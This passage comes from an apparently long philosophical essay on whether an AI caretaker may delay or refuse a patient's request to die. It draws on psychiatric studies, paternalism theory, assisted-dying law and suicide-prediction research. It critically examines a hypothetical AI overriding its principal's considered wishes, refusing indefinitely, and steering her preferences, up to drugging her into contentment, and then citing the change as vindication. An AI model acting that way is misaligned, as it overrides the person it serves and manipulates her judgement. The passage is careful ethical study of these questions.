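The ten-country figure comes from *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, in which 847 of 1,353 patients approved of their admission. These patients were about two-thirds of the original group, so roughly 680 people are missing:

- if everyone missing disapproved: 847 ÷ 2,030 = 42 percent approved
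- if everyone missing approved: 1,524 ÷ 2,030 = 75 percent approved

Some of the people who approved had never objected. In *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. If the same was true across Europe, and those patients kept their view, then about 44 percent of the patients who had objected changed their minds, not 63 percent. This rough calculation combines two studies, but the result is close to the 39 percent in the American hospitals.

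The way staff treat patients seems to affect whether the patients later approve of their admission. In the ten-country study, 58 percent of those who had received medication by force approved, compared with 65 percent of the rest. Across the European sites, approval at three months ranged from 46 percent in Sweden to 86 percent in Italy, and differences in diagnosis or severity did not explain the gap. It is unlikely that patients who refuse hospital are mistaken almost twice as often in Naples as in Örebro, so the percentages must partly reflect the hospitals, the law or what people in each country expect of doctors.

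Approval of an intervention does not always last either. The Norwegian paper cites the English study, in which researchers interviewed 396 patients again after a year and found that only 40 percent thought their admission was justified. In another group of 68 patients, the share who thought their admission had been necessary fell from 72 percent to 60 percent over a year, and most of those who changed their minds became more critical. If a wish to die is suspect because it may not last, so is approval of an intervention.

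A percentage can also leave out mixed feelings. *Impact of coercive measures on life stories* (2011) reports interviews with 15 people who had been in hospital against their will. Some remembered it as a "necessary emergency brake" and others as an "unnecessary overreaction", while a third view was that the practice needed improvement. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* found that many patients later accepted that they had needed hospital care, sometimes under compulsion, but viewed inpatient treatment negatively overall.

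The London study is the most useful for deciding whether a change of mind shows an earlier error, because its researchers assessed at admission, before any change of mind, whether patients could understand and weigh the decision about their treatment. They followed 94 patients who could not. Thirty-five had regained this capacity when the researchers saw them again, and 29 of them said that the doctors had made the right decisions for them. Some were about to go home and may have said what they thought staff wanted to hear. Even so, the result suggests that people who lose the ability to decide through illness and regain it through treatment usually agree that others needed to step in.

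None of these patients was in Ruth's position. Many had a psychotic illness, and only about a quarter of the English patients had been admitted because of a risk to themselves. The question was whether they should have been in hospital for a time, not whether somebody should have refused their request to die. If an assessment found that depression or grief had left Ruth unable to weigh her decision, the London result would give the caretaker good reason to expect her to approve later, but the caretaker would have no comparable evidence of what she would say if she could weigh it.

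## When the evidence justifies delay and when it justifies refusal

If a wish to die may pass, a caretaker has reason to wait and see whether it does. But each month that Ruth goes on asking is evidence that her wish will not pass, so this reason for delay weakens the longer she continues.

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's two kinds of paternalism

The unsafe bridge that the philosopher C. L. Ten discusses comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says that when there is no time to warn the person about to cross, an onlooker may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only possibly dangerous, Mill allows a warning but not force, since only the person crossing can judge whether the risk is worth taking. He makes exceptions for children,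 people who are delirious, and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

The bridge is an imperfect model for suicide, because someone who wants to die may know exactly what will happen. Mill's exceptions are more useful. On the evening his business fails, Owen can hardly think about anything else, so a friend may do more than warn him. Ruth has had a long time to think, so the caretaker would need some evidence that she cannot think properly now before doing the same.

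The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built a general theory on exceptions like these in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson explains and attacks the theory in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Feinberg accepts soft paternalism, which stops only choices that are not really voluntary, and rejects hard paternalism, which overrides voluntary ones too. A choice is not fully voluntary if the person is under duress, is wrong about an important fact, is too upset to think clearly, reasons badly or has not considered the matter carefully. Few choices are free of all these defects, so Feinberg requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough". The standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the harm, so it is very high for a request to die.

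In an earlier essay, quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Feinberg also allowed the state to intervene temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary. This is the best justification for making Ruth wait, because the caretaker does not need to have found anything wrong with her request yet.

A forecast that Ruth will change her mind does not make her choice less voluntary. Arneson gives the example of young adults who choose to smoke, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. If their choice is voluntary enough, a soft paternalist cannot justify stopping them for the sake of their older selves. Likewise, overruling a sufficiently voluntary request from Ruth would be hard paternalism even if she were certain to approve of being overruled ten years later.

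A caretaker could abuse Feinberg's rising standard of voluntariness by always finding Ruth's choice not quite careful enough. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope argues that Feinberg himself stretched soft paternalism to cover interference that is actually hard paternalism. If no request to die could ever be voluntary enough, the caretaker would be refusing everyone while claiming to test their choices.

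### Cholbi and Szasz on stopping a suicide

Feinberg's theory is mainly about criminal law, but Cholbi's *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention* applies a form of soft paternalism to suicide. On his view, others may interfere only to stop a person from defeating their own aims, and only if something such as a mental disorder has distorted that person's reasoning. Ordinary mistakes do not justify interference, because people make them so often that stopping them each time would leave them little freedom. Others may not correct the aims themselves, so someone who lives to count blades of grass has the same protection as someone who lives to save the rainforests.

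Cholbi concludes that there is a presumption in favour of stopping a suicide, which evidence about the individual can defeat. He gives two reasons for it:

- By most accounts, 70 to 95 percent of people who die by suicide have a mental illness, which may have distorted their reasoning.
- If the person's reasoning is distorted, the harm is severe, imminent and irreversible.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, as Cholbi acknowledges, because doctors use suicidal thoughts to help diagnose some of these illnesses. If Ruth's reasoning proved sound, then under Cholbi's theory, the caretaker would not be justified in overruling her just because her condition was treatable.

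Cholbi's theory has a gap when people no longer have any aims for others to protect, a condition he calls suicidal nihilism. His example is Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Immanuel Kant in 1793 that nothing attracted her any more. Cholbi finds it puzzling that his theory forbids forcing help on some of the people who might benefit most. Transience offers a partial answer. During a crisis, an onlooker can't tell whether someone has lost all their aims or only the hope of achieving them, and people who have lost only hope still have aims to protect. A short delay gives a helper time to find out which is true.

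Force can also do harm that outlasts the delay. In a more recent article on Blog of the APA, Cholbi warns that involuntary hospitalisation can make people less employable, weaken their relationships and leave them with trauma and a sense of stigma, all of which are associated with suicidal thoughts. Holding someone until a wish to die passes could therefore help to bring the wish back. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide*, Cholbi says that pleading with someone or recommending counselling needs little justification, and that coercion should be in proportion to how seriously the person seems to intend to die.

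The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz opposed coercion altogether. According to a summary in *The Ethics of Suicide*, he held that suicide is a choice, not a symptom of disease, and that psychiatrists and police must respect it. He thought preventing it by force or deception infantilises and dehumanises people. This is a serious objection to the lasting control an AI caretaker could have over Ruth. It is a much weaker objection to stopping someone for one night, because many survivors say they acted within minutes of deciding, and most of the London patients who regained the capacity to decide agreed that they should have been treated.

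### How the law sets a time limit

Laws on emergency detention limit how long a hospital can hold someone on the chance that a crisis will pass. California allows up to 72 hours if a mental disorder makes the person a danger to themselves. England's Mental Health Act 1983 allows up to 28 days for assessment. When the time runs out, the hospital has to release the person, get their agreement to stay or establish a further legal ground for keeping them.

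Laws on assisted dying often set a minimum waiting period. Belgium's 2002 law requires at least a month between a written request and euthanasia if doctors do not expect the person to die soon. Austria's 2022 law set a wait of twelve weeks, or two weeks for someone in the terminal phase of an illness.

Canada's *Criminal Code* requires at least 90 clear days between the start of the first assessment and an assisted death, but only for people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. Practitioners may shorten this wait if the person is about to lose the capacity to consent. The *Legislative Summary of Bill C-7* explains that in 2019 a Quebec court ruled against restricting assisted dying to people whose death was foreseeable. Parliament responded in 2021 with a separate procedure for everyone else.

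*No Loitering*, a 2025 article in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics, objects to calling these 90 days a "waiting" or "reflection" period, because they are for assessment. One of the practitioners must have expertise in the person's condition or consult someone who does. The practitioners must also offer consultations about services such as counselling, disability support and palliative care, and agree that the person has seriously considered the available ways to relieve their suffering. If the caretaker only waits, it will learn whether Ruth's wish lasts, but if it also uses the time to assess her, it may find a treatment she did not know about.

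The assessment can take longer than 90 days. Canada's justice minister told parliamentarians, according to openparliament.ca, that it would probably take much longer for someone whose only condition was a mental illness. Health Canada says some assessments last years. But once practitioners have found a person eligible and the minimum period has ended, that person decides whether to proceed. They must have a chance to withdraw and must consent again immediately before the procedure. The law does not let practitioners refuse on the ground that the wish might still pass.

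In 2024, 1,233 Canadian requests from people whose death was not foreseeable reached an outcome:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted death | 732 | 59% |
| Found ineligible | 321 | 26% |
| Withdrawn | 116 | 9% |
| Died of another cause | 64 | 5% |

Most of the 321 refusals were based on the person's illness rather than their state of mind. Practitioners found that 186 people were not in an advanced state of irreversible decline, 48 could not make decisions about their health, and nine had not made the request voluntarily. Assessors can stop at the first criterion a person fails to meet, so the true number failing each criterion may be higher.

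### What waiting does to the odds

Waiting can quickly change what the caretaker should believe. Suppose 1,000 people ask to die. For 900 of them the wish is transient, with a half-life of one month, so half of the remaining transient wishes end each month. The other 100 have a persistent wish that does not end. These numbers do not come from a study and were chosen to match the nine in ten in Ruth's story.

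The chance that a wish still present after *t* months is persistent is:

- 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵗ)

| Months since the request | Transient wishes left | Persistent wishes | Chance that a remaining wish is persistent | Chance that it ends in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 450 | 100 | 18% | 41% |
| 3 | about 113 | 100 | 47% | 26% |
| 6 | about 14 | 100 | 88% | 6% |
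| 12 | fewer than 1 | 100 | over 99% | 0.1% |

The evidence for delay weakens as the delay goes on, because the people whose wishes pass quickly stop asking. If Ruth is still asking to die after six months, the caretaker can no longer tell her that nine in ten people like her change their minds. That figure covers everyone who asked. Only about one in eight of those still asking after six months will change their minds, and Ruth is now in that group even if she has said nothing new.

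A wish to die that has lasted a year may still be a mistake, but the caretaker could no longer assume that the wish will probably pass, so it would have to identify the mistake.

### When the assumptions fail

Real wishes may pass much more slowly. In the Irish study of people over 50, 28 percent of those interviewed again still reported a wish to die after two years. If 10 percent of the wishes were persistent, the half-life of the others would be about 10.3 months. This is a rough estimate from a study of wishes, not requests, but it greatly changes how much a legal waiting period can reveal:

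| Length of wait | Chance that a remaining wish is persistent, with a half-life of 1 month | With a half-life of 10.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Belgium) | 18% | 11% |
| 12 weeks (Austria) | 43% | 12% |
| 90 days (Canada) | 46% | 12% |
| 2 years | over 99% | 36% |

With the slower half-life, an assessor learns almost nothing about whether the wish will last just by waiting 90 days. Any value in the waiting period would have to come from what else the assessor finds out during it.

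The length of a justified delay also depends on what share of wishes are persistent at the start. Few Canadians withdraw a formal request to die, so suppose that half of the wishes behind these requests are persistent. With a half-life of one month, the chance that a remaining wish is persistent would reach 89 percent after three months, compared with 47 percent in the original example. A caretaker that relied on figures drawn from all wishes to die would make people with a settled request wait too long.

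Some wishes to die end and then return. Suppose that whenever the caretaker checks, 5 percent of the people whose first wish has passed are in a new crisis. After six months, the people who say they want to die would include about 44 in a new crisis, 14 whose first wish has not yet ended, and 100 whose wish is persistent. The chance that someone who says yes has a persistent wish would then be 63 percent, compared with 88 percent if no wishes returned. If the caretaker asks only once, waiting longer cannot raise that chance above 69 percent. Asking on several days would help, because a short crisis is unlikely to coincide with all of them.

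The caretaker could instead restart the waiting period whenever the wish goes away. Marta, whose episodes come once a week, would then never complete even a one-month wait. The rule would also give people a reason to hide their good days. Someone months into the wait who reported feeling better for a week would have to start over, so the caretaker would stop hearing about the improvements it most needed to know about.

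Other people will hide the wish itself. A patient in hospital may say whatever seems likely to get them released, and Ruth may stop asking because she has concluded that asking is pointless. Suppose 20 of the 100 people with a persistent wish tell the caretaker that they feel better. It will then record that 92 percent of wishes passed, when the true figure is 90, and it will be more confident about making the next person wait. Those 20 people will also stop getting the help they would have had if they had been honest.

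### The case for one more day

Even after a year, the caretaker can still argue for waiting one more day, because death is final and Ruth can ask again tomorrow. If that argument is good today, it seems to be just as good tomorrow, so the caretaker could use it to delay indefinitely.

Burri's work on the value of keeping options open shows what is missing. Waiting has this value only if there is something still to learn and the person can reconsider once they have learned it. The value also has to exceed the cost of waiting. In a simple version of her model, waiting is worthwhile if:

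- chance of a change in the next period × value of the life regained > suffering during that period

Suppose one month of Ruth's present life counts as −1 and a good month as +1, and that she would have 20 good years (240 months) if her wish passed. With the original half-life of one month, the left-hand side is:

- at the start: 45% × 240 = 108
- after six months: 6.2% × 240 = about 15
- after ten months: 0.44% × 240 = just over 1
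- after eleven months: 0.22% × 240 = about 0.5

Each month of suffering counts as 1, so the argument supports waiting by a huge margin at first but no longer supports it after eleven months. Asking Ruth for one more day at a time does not change this, because a day brings about a thirtieth of a month's suffering and about a thirtieth of the chance that something will change.

The sum tests an argument for making Ruth wait. Nobody should use it to decide whether to go on living, because its numbers are invented and someone in despair is likely to put the chance of improvement far too low. The sum also holds the suffering fixed, though a helper can often reduce it. Burri recommends easing suicidal people's suffering and helping them investigate whether their situation is as bad as it seems. Pain relief would make waiting easier for Ruth, and would be worth giving her whatever she decided.

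Suppose medicine could give Ruth 1,000 good years (12,000 months) instead of 20. If her wish can end only in the way the original example assumes, this fiftyfold increase extends the justified delay only from 11 months to 16, because the chance of a change roughly halves every month.

The prospect of new treatments can keep the argument going for much longer, because that chance need not shrink. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each month of a new treatment that would make Ruth's life good again:

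- with 240 months left: 0.5% × 240 = 1.2
- with 200 months left: 0.5% × 200 = 1

At first the treatment is worth waiting for, but because Ruth is getting older, the expected gain no longer exceeds the suffering after 40 months. If she had 12,000 months left to live, waiting would be worthwhile for more than 980 years. An AI able to run Ruth's care might also be speeding up medical research, so it could not dismiss either the treatment or such a long life as fantasy.

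The caretaker would still have to keep revising the 0.5 percent estimate. Ten years without a useful treatment would be evidence that the estimate was too high, just as Ruth's continued asking is evidence that her wish is persistent. A specific prospect, such as a trial that will report in March, is a much better reason to wait than a general hope that a treatment will be found.

### When delay becomes refusal

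The argument from keeping options open works only if the caretaker might later agree to let the person die, because choosing life now is safer if the person can still choose to die later. Burri gives the example of a family deciding whether doctors should start life support for an unresponsive relative. If the relative could wake to an unbearable life with no way to end it, it might be better for them if the doctors never started.

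Burri also discusses a suggestion by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck that taboos against suicide may be useful because people in despair overlook the chance that things will improve. She objects that a taboo puts the same pressure on everyone, including people who have not overlooked that chance, and may prolong their suffering. A caretaker that refused every request would have the same fault, and it would have far more power than a taboo.

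Soft paternalism can justify a delay meant to find something out. Before the delay starts, the caretaker should be able to tell Ruth how long it will last, what the caretaker hopes to learn, and what result would lead the caretaker to agree. If no result would change the caretaker's answer, it has already refused her, even if it promises to ask again every month.

The caretaker can also refuse for as long as an identified defect lasts. If an assessment finds that grief has left Ruth unable to weigh her decision, the caretaker should say no, help her with the grief and ask her again once she can decide. The refusal could last years without becoming hard paternalism, provided the caretaker keeps checking whether she can decide and does not treat the request itself as proof that she can't.

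Marta's case shows that repeated interference need not amount to permanent refusal. A friend who stops her from acting in every episode may do so hundreds of times, but Marta can say on her calm days whether she wants this. Feinberg thought that people have the authority to bind their future selves. If Marta asks her friend to stop her whenever an episode comes, the friend is carrying out her wishes and does not need a theory of paternalism to justify interfering.

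The caretaker would need to defend hard paternalism to refuse Ruth permanently after an assessment has found her choice voluntary and informed. Arneson argues in his paper on Feinberg that an absolute ban on hard paternalism is fanatical, because the good at stake may be enormous and the interference very slight, as with seat belt laws. Shafer-Landau (2005) writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* that Feinberg's case against it once convinced him but that he is now less sure.

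Arneson's argument is strongest when the interference is slight. It would support asking Ruth to try a new painkiller for two weeks, even if she were sure it would not help. Permanently refusing her request to die is one of the most severe interferences possible, because it decides how she will spend every remaining day. To justify it, the caretaker would have to show that a longer life would benefit her enough to outweigh both her suffering and her own informed judgement of what her life is worth. The fact that most other people stop wanting to die is not evidence that she would benefit this much.

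## What a far better informed AI could know, and what it could not infer

The caretaker in Ruth's story starts from a base rate but claims to have a better forecast, one about Ruth herself. Research on predicting suicide gives some idea of how reliable such forecasts are today, although it covers deaths and self-harm rather than how long a wish to die lasts. A much better informed AI might be far more accurate. But even if it knew exactly what Ruth would want in two years, it would still have to decide how much that should count now, and it might be able to change what she will want.

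### How well researchers can predict suicide

*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a widely cited 2017 review by Franklin and colleagues of 365 long-term studies, which found that prediction had not improved in 50 years and that any single risk factor predicted only slightly better than chance. Clinicians combine several factors, but this doesn't solve the problem. In a review of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, 5.5 percent of the high-risk group died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9 percent of everyone else. High-risk patients were about six times as likely to die by suicide, but about 95 percent of them did not. Further analyses suggested that 44 percent of the patients who died by suicide had not been in the high-risk group.

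Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies of machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large sets of records. The studies covered 35 million records. They conclude that the models are no better than older rating scales and should not decide who gets treatment. The models for suicide flagged 45 percent of the people who later died by it (their sensitivity) and cleared 95 percent of the people who did not (their specificity), but only about 6 percent of the people they flagged died by suicide.

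Some studies test models that predict self-harm on equal numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves, which makes a rare outcome look common and usually makes a model seem more accurate. The models had a sensitivity of 82 percent in studies that selected people by outcome, but only 46 percent in studies that followed a whole group.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models and measured performance by the C index, roughly the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to someone who goes on to have the outcome than to someone who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In tests on new groups of people, the median score was 0.81, similar to models in other areas of medicine. Five models did well enough for Seyedsalehi and colleagues to reject the general pessimism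 about predicting suicide. However, researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new groups, and the review rated all the original studies at high risk of bias.

The two reviews are compatible, because a model can rank people well by risk even though most of those it flags will live. A clinic can use the ranking to decide whom to call first, but not to predict what will happen to any one person.

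One recent model seems much more accurate. *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* (Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of more than 32,000 people receiving mental health care from a hospital in Catalonia. The best model found 86 percent of the patients with suicidal behaviour, and 58 percent of the patients it flagged had such behaviour. But suicidal behaviour was fairly common in the study, at 8.5 percent of patients, because it included 2,604 people who had attempted suicide as well as 160 who had died by it. If the model had been equally good at finding an outcome that affected only 0.4 percent of people, fewer than 6 percent of those it flagged would have had it.

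### The same test on two different questions

Suppose a clinic uses a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity to predict who will die by suicide within a year, in a group where the risk is 0.4 percent. The caretaker uses an equally accurate test to predict who will still wish to die in two years, in a group where 28 percent will, the rate among those interviewed again in the Irish study of people over 50.

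| For every 10,000 people | Dies by suicide within a year | Still wishes to die after two years |
|---|---|---|
| People with this outcome | 40 | 2,800 |
| Correctly flagged | 32 | 2,240 |
| Missed | 8 | 560 |
| Wrongly flagged | 996 | 720 |
| Share of flagged people with the outcome | 32 of 1,028 (3%) | 2,240 of 2,960 (76%) |

The test is invented, but a suicide rate of 0.4 percent is realistic. Among 16,130 people who went to an Oxford hospital after self-harm, 0.5 percent died by confirmed suicide within a year (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026, *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*).

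In both columns, a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by eight (80 percent ÷ 10 percent):

- suicide: odds of 0.4 to 99.6 become 3.2 to 99.6, or about 3 percent
- lasting wish: odds of 28 to 72 become 224 to 72, or about 76 percent

Spittal and colleagues estimate that the multiplier for real models of suicide is about ten, so a flag from the invented test is about as informative as a flag from a real model, although the invented test misses fewer people. The difference between 3 and 76 percent is due to the rarity of suicide.

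Teismann and colleagues regard this as a structural limit that better methods are unlikely to remove. The limit is severe, but arithmetic alone does not rule out accurate prediction. If the test wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of people instead of 10 percent, about half of its warnings about suicide would be correct. A far better informed AI might manage that, though it would also have to foresee chance events, such as whether a friend calls at the right moment.

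Current models' poor record on predicting suicide therefore doesn't show whether an AI would be good or bad at predicting a change of mind. Both 2025 reviews covered only models of suicide and self-harm, so they don't report how well a model predicts whether a wish to die will last.

Both predictions are also harder over shorter periods, because fewer people die or change their minds in that time. Teismann and colleagues estimate that a typical assessment of people leaving psychiatric hospital would wrongly flag about 77 people for every correct prediction of suicide over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day. If wishes to die ended at a steady rate that left 28 percent of them after two years, only about 5 percent would end in the first month. Of the people the invented test predicted would change their minds that month, only about three in ten would do so.

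Even over two years, the test makes serious mistakes in both directions. It misses one lasting wish in five, so a caretaker that relied on it would wrongly tell 560 people that their wish would pass. Granting requests because the test had flagged them would be worse, since 720 of the 2,960 people it flagged would later stop wanting to die. A forecast that is right 76 percent of the time may be worth telling Ruth about, but is far too uncertain to justify an irreversible act by itself.

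Better information could reduce both kinds of mistake. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* notes that official registers, the source of data for many models, leave out suicidal thoughts, hopelessness, changeable moods and sudden crises. Ruth's caretaker talks to her every day and would know about all of these. But it could learn which signs matter only from people whose later wishes were recorded, and people who died by suicide or had an assisted death can't say what they would have wanted two years later. If the people who died had the most lasting wishes to die, the caretaker would overestimate the chance that such a wish will pass.

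### What happens to "nine in ten"

A base rate is the best guide for someone who knows nothing else about a person. As the caretaker learns more about Ruth, its forecast should move away from the base rate, and for some people it will move towards predicting that the wish to die will last.

Suppose the caretaker uses the same test on 1,000 people like Ruth, of whom nine in ten will stop wanting to die:

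| The test's prediction | People | Wish passes | Wish lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will pass | 830 | 810 (98%) | 20 (2%) |
| It will last | 170 | 90 (53%) | 80 (47%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 (10%) |

Once the caretaker has these results, 90 percent is the wrong figure to give anyone. If Ruth is among the 830, her chance of changing her mind is 98 percent, which is a better argument for waiting than the base rate. If she is among the 170, her chance is close to even. It would be misleading to keep telling her that nine in ten people change their minds, even though that is true of the group.

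With a perfect forecast, the caretaker would know which 900 wishes will pass and which 100 will not. It could no longer cite the 900 as a reason to refuse the 100. The argument for setting Ruth's request aside relies both on the fact that most wishes pass and on the AI's superior knowledge of individuals. These are in tension, because the more the AI knows about Ruth, the less relevant it is that most people's wishes pass.

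The caretaker might avoid this by predicting that everyone's wish will pass, but it would then be wrong about 100 people in every 1,000. An AI with accurate forecasts has to tell some people that they will probably go on wanting to die. If it also refuses their requests, it needs a reason other than transience.

### Learning something and coming to want something else

Suppose the caretaker knows for certain that Ruth will want to live two years from now. Whether it can infer anything from this about her request today depends on why her desire will change.

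*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of change in what people want. Sometimes people change their minds because they learn something or think more carefully, and an AI can then aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But people also change through drift, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to the conditions they live in, which may be oppressive. The paper argues that in these cases the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones.

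If Ruth would withdraw her request on learning about a new treatment for her pain, the caretaker should tell her about it. But suppose her pain will stay the same and she will gradually stop minding that she can't leave the house. The caretaker could tell her everything it knows and she might still want to die today. A more accurate forecast would not settle how to weigh what she wants now against what she would want later.

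The caretaker might object that its forecast is itself information, and that Ruth can't imagine how contented she will be. It could describe her probable life in detail and introduce her to people who have adapted to similar illnesses. If she then changed her mind, the caretaker would have good reason to think her request had depended on a failure of imagination. If she still wanted to die, it could no longer call her uninformed.

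Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose AI assistant should follow an ideal of good assistance rather than satisfy preferences as such. When a person faces a hard choice, a good assistant would help them make the most informed choice possible without deciding which option is best. This fits Ruth's case fairly well, but the ideal also allows a person's values to take priority over an immediate request. If Ruth had always put her sister first and was now ignoring her, the caretaker could raise that with her. It would be relying on what Ruth values today, so it would not need to forecast anything.

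### Why watching someone's choices is not enough

A change of answer may not mean that a preference has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people repeatedly chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They took part in three to five sessions within two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same question between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

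If an answer varies only by chance, asking again helps. Suppose Ruth has a settled view but gives the opposite answer one day in ten. If the caretaker asks her on five separate days, the chance that at least three answers are misleading is under 1 percent. But when a change isn't due to chance, asking again can't settle which answer to follow. Keswani and colleagues found that some people took fewer features of the patients into account as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if it came from reflection, but it can't tell which from the choices alone.

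The study by Keswani and colleagues lasted only days and concerned strangers' kidneys, so its percentages can't be applied to someone deciding whether to go on living. But its advice that AI developers ask people for their reasons as well as their choices still applies.

A deeper problem is that the same behaviour can come from very different preferences. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI cannot identify the right ones by favouring the simplest explanation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even the theory that people consistently act against their own preferences can fit the observations as well as a sensible theory.

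The effect is easy to reproduce with a standard formula for learning preferences from choices. The formula makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably people choose what they value. A negative β would describe someone who tends to choose the opposite. Give living a value of 0 and compare two explanations of Ruth's request:

- Ruth wants to die and usually chooses what she wants (value of dying = 1, β = 2)
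- Ruth wants to live and usually chooses the opposite of what she wants (value of dying = −1, β = −2)

In both cases β × value is 2, so both explanations predict that she will ask to die on 88 percent of the days when the caretaker asks her, and ten thousand more answers would not favour either explanation.

The second explanation is implausible in that form, but a milder version is quite plausible. Ruth may want to live, while depression keeps leading her to ask for death. The caretaker could predict her requests perfectly on either theory. It could also predict that they will stop in two years, either because her values will change or because her depression will lift. To choose between the theories, it needs other evidence, such as signs of depression in how she reasons about other matters, and assumptions about what good reasoning looks like. People often make such assumptions about each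 other, usually without trouble. But the caretaker would have to defend its assumptions to Ruth, and could not claim to have found them in her records.

This also limits what may be the best technical argument for an AI that sometimes disobeys. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. A caretaker that had known Ruth for years could reasonably question a sudden order that contradicted everything else she had told it. However, the robot does worse if it misjudges what the person cares about or how rational they are, so the paper suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. The robot also tries to infer a single underlying set of preferences, so the result does not establish whether Ruth's earlier or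 later preferences should count if they really change.

### An AI that can make its forecast come true

An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the moon. Ruth's caretaker runs her household and her medical care, so what she wants in two years depends partly on what it does. Suppose it is considering three plans:

| What the caretaker does | Chance that Ruth no longer wants to die in two years |
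|---|---|
| Refuses her request and waits | 60% |
| Refuses, treats her pain better and helps her find company | 90% |
| Refuses and gives her a drug that keeps her content whatever happens | 99% |

The percentages measure how effective each plan is at changing Ruth's mind, so the caretaker can't use them as independent evidence that something is wrong with what she wants now. Her wish today is the same in every row, yet if the passing of a wish showed that it had been a mistake, hers would look most mistaken under the plan with the drug.

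The same reasoning would apply to a caretaker that favoured granting requests. It could neglect Ruth's pain for two years, observe that she still wanted to die, and present this as proof that her wish was authentic.

None of this counts against treating Ruth's pain or helping her find company. The reasoning is circular only if the caretaker changes her mind and then cites the change as proof that it was right to refuse. Evidence gathered beforehand would avoid this problem. The caretaker could identify a false belief before trying to correct it, or ask Ruth which ways of changing her mind she would accept. She might welcome better pain relief but object strongly to the drug.

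In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for AI that affects what people want. Kanwal and Tran explain in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that the framework treats preferences as part of the world the AI acts on, so each action can change both a person's circumstances and how they later judge them. Carroll's group found that existing training methods implicitly favour preferences from different moments. Training AI to imitate people favours the preferences they had at the start, while training it on their ratings favours the judgements they make after using the AI, when it may already have influenced them.

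Carroll's group also considered a very cautious rule, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the AI would often end up doing nothing. In Ruth's case, it is also unclear what "doing nothing" means. Her request can't go ahead without the caretaker's agreement, so if the caretaker does nothing, it has refused her. But in a world without the caretaker, Ruth could use the law on assisted dying as other people do, so compared with that world, refusing her would be the intervention. The outcome of her case depends on which comparison is used, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

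Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence what people want, and propose limits on how much. Their rule compares a person's expected preferences under the AI with what they would be under some baseline. It limits both the gap at any one time and the total over the whole period. Suppose the caretaker measures Ruth's wish to die from 0 to 10:

| Months from now | Expected wish under the baseline | Expected wish with the caretaker | Gap |
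|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 18 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 24 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

If the limits were 3 at any one time and 8 in total, this plan would break both, since the largest gap is 4 and the total is 10.

A limit like this would forbid a drug that abruptly made Ruth content. But it depends only on the size of the shift, so it would also forbid a painkiller that worked very well. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline varies with the setting, and that for an educational AI it might be a human tutor. For Ruth, it could be the care of a good doctor and attentive friends. Pain relief that any good doctor would provide would then not count toward the caretaker's limit, while the first drug would still exceed it.

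They also propose that the person should endorse the outcome by the preferences they have at the end. This test is not much use for Ruth because both decisions can pass it. If the caretaker refuses and she comes to love her life, she will endorse the refusal, but if it agrees, she will die with preferences that favor its decision. The test would also reward a caretaker for producing the approval it needed, which is one reason to combine it with limits on influence.

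Kanwal and Tran also propose that an AI should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what that person wants. This favours delay but not permanent refusal, because they define keeping options open partly as preserving the person's control over their own future. They do not discuss requests to die, and they leave others to decide how large each limit should be.

### Lives longer than anyone has lived

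Even the best forecast has to start from what has happened to other people. The longest follow-up of people who had attempted suicide, the Helsinki study, lasted 37 years and tracked deaths. Studies of the wish to die usually lasted between a few days and a few years. Human data therefore cover about four decades at most, and come only from people with ordinary lifespans.

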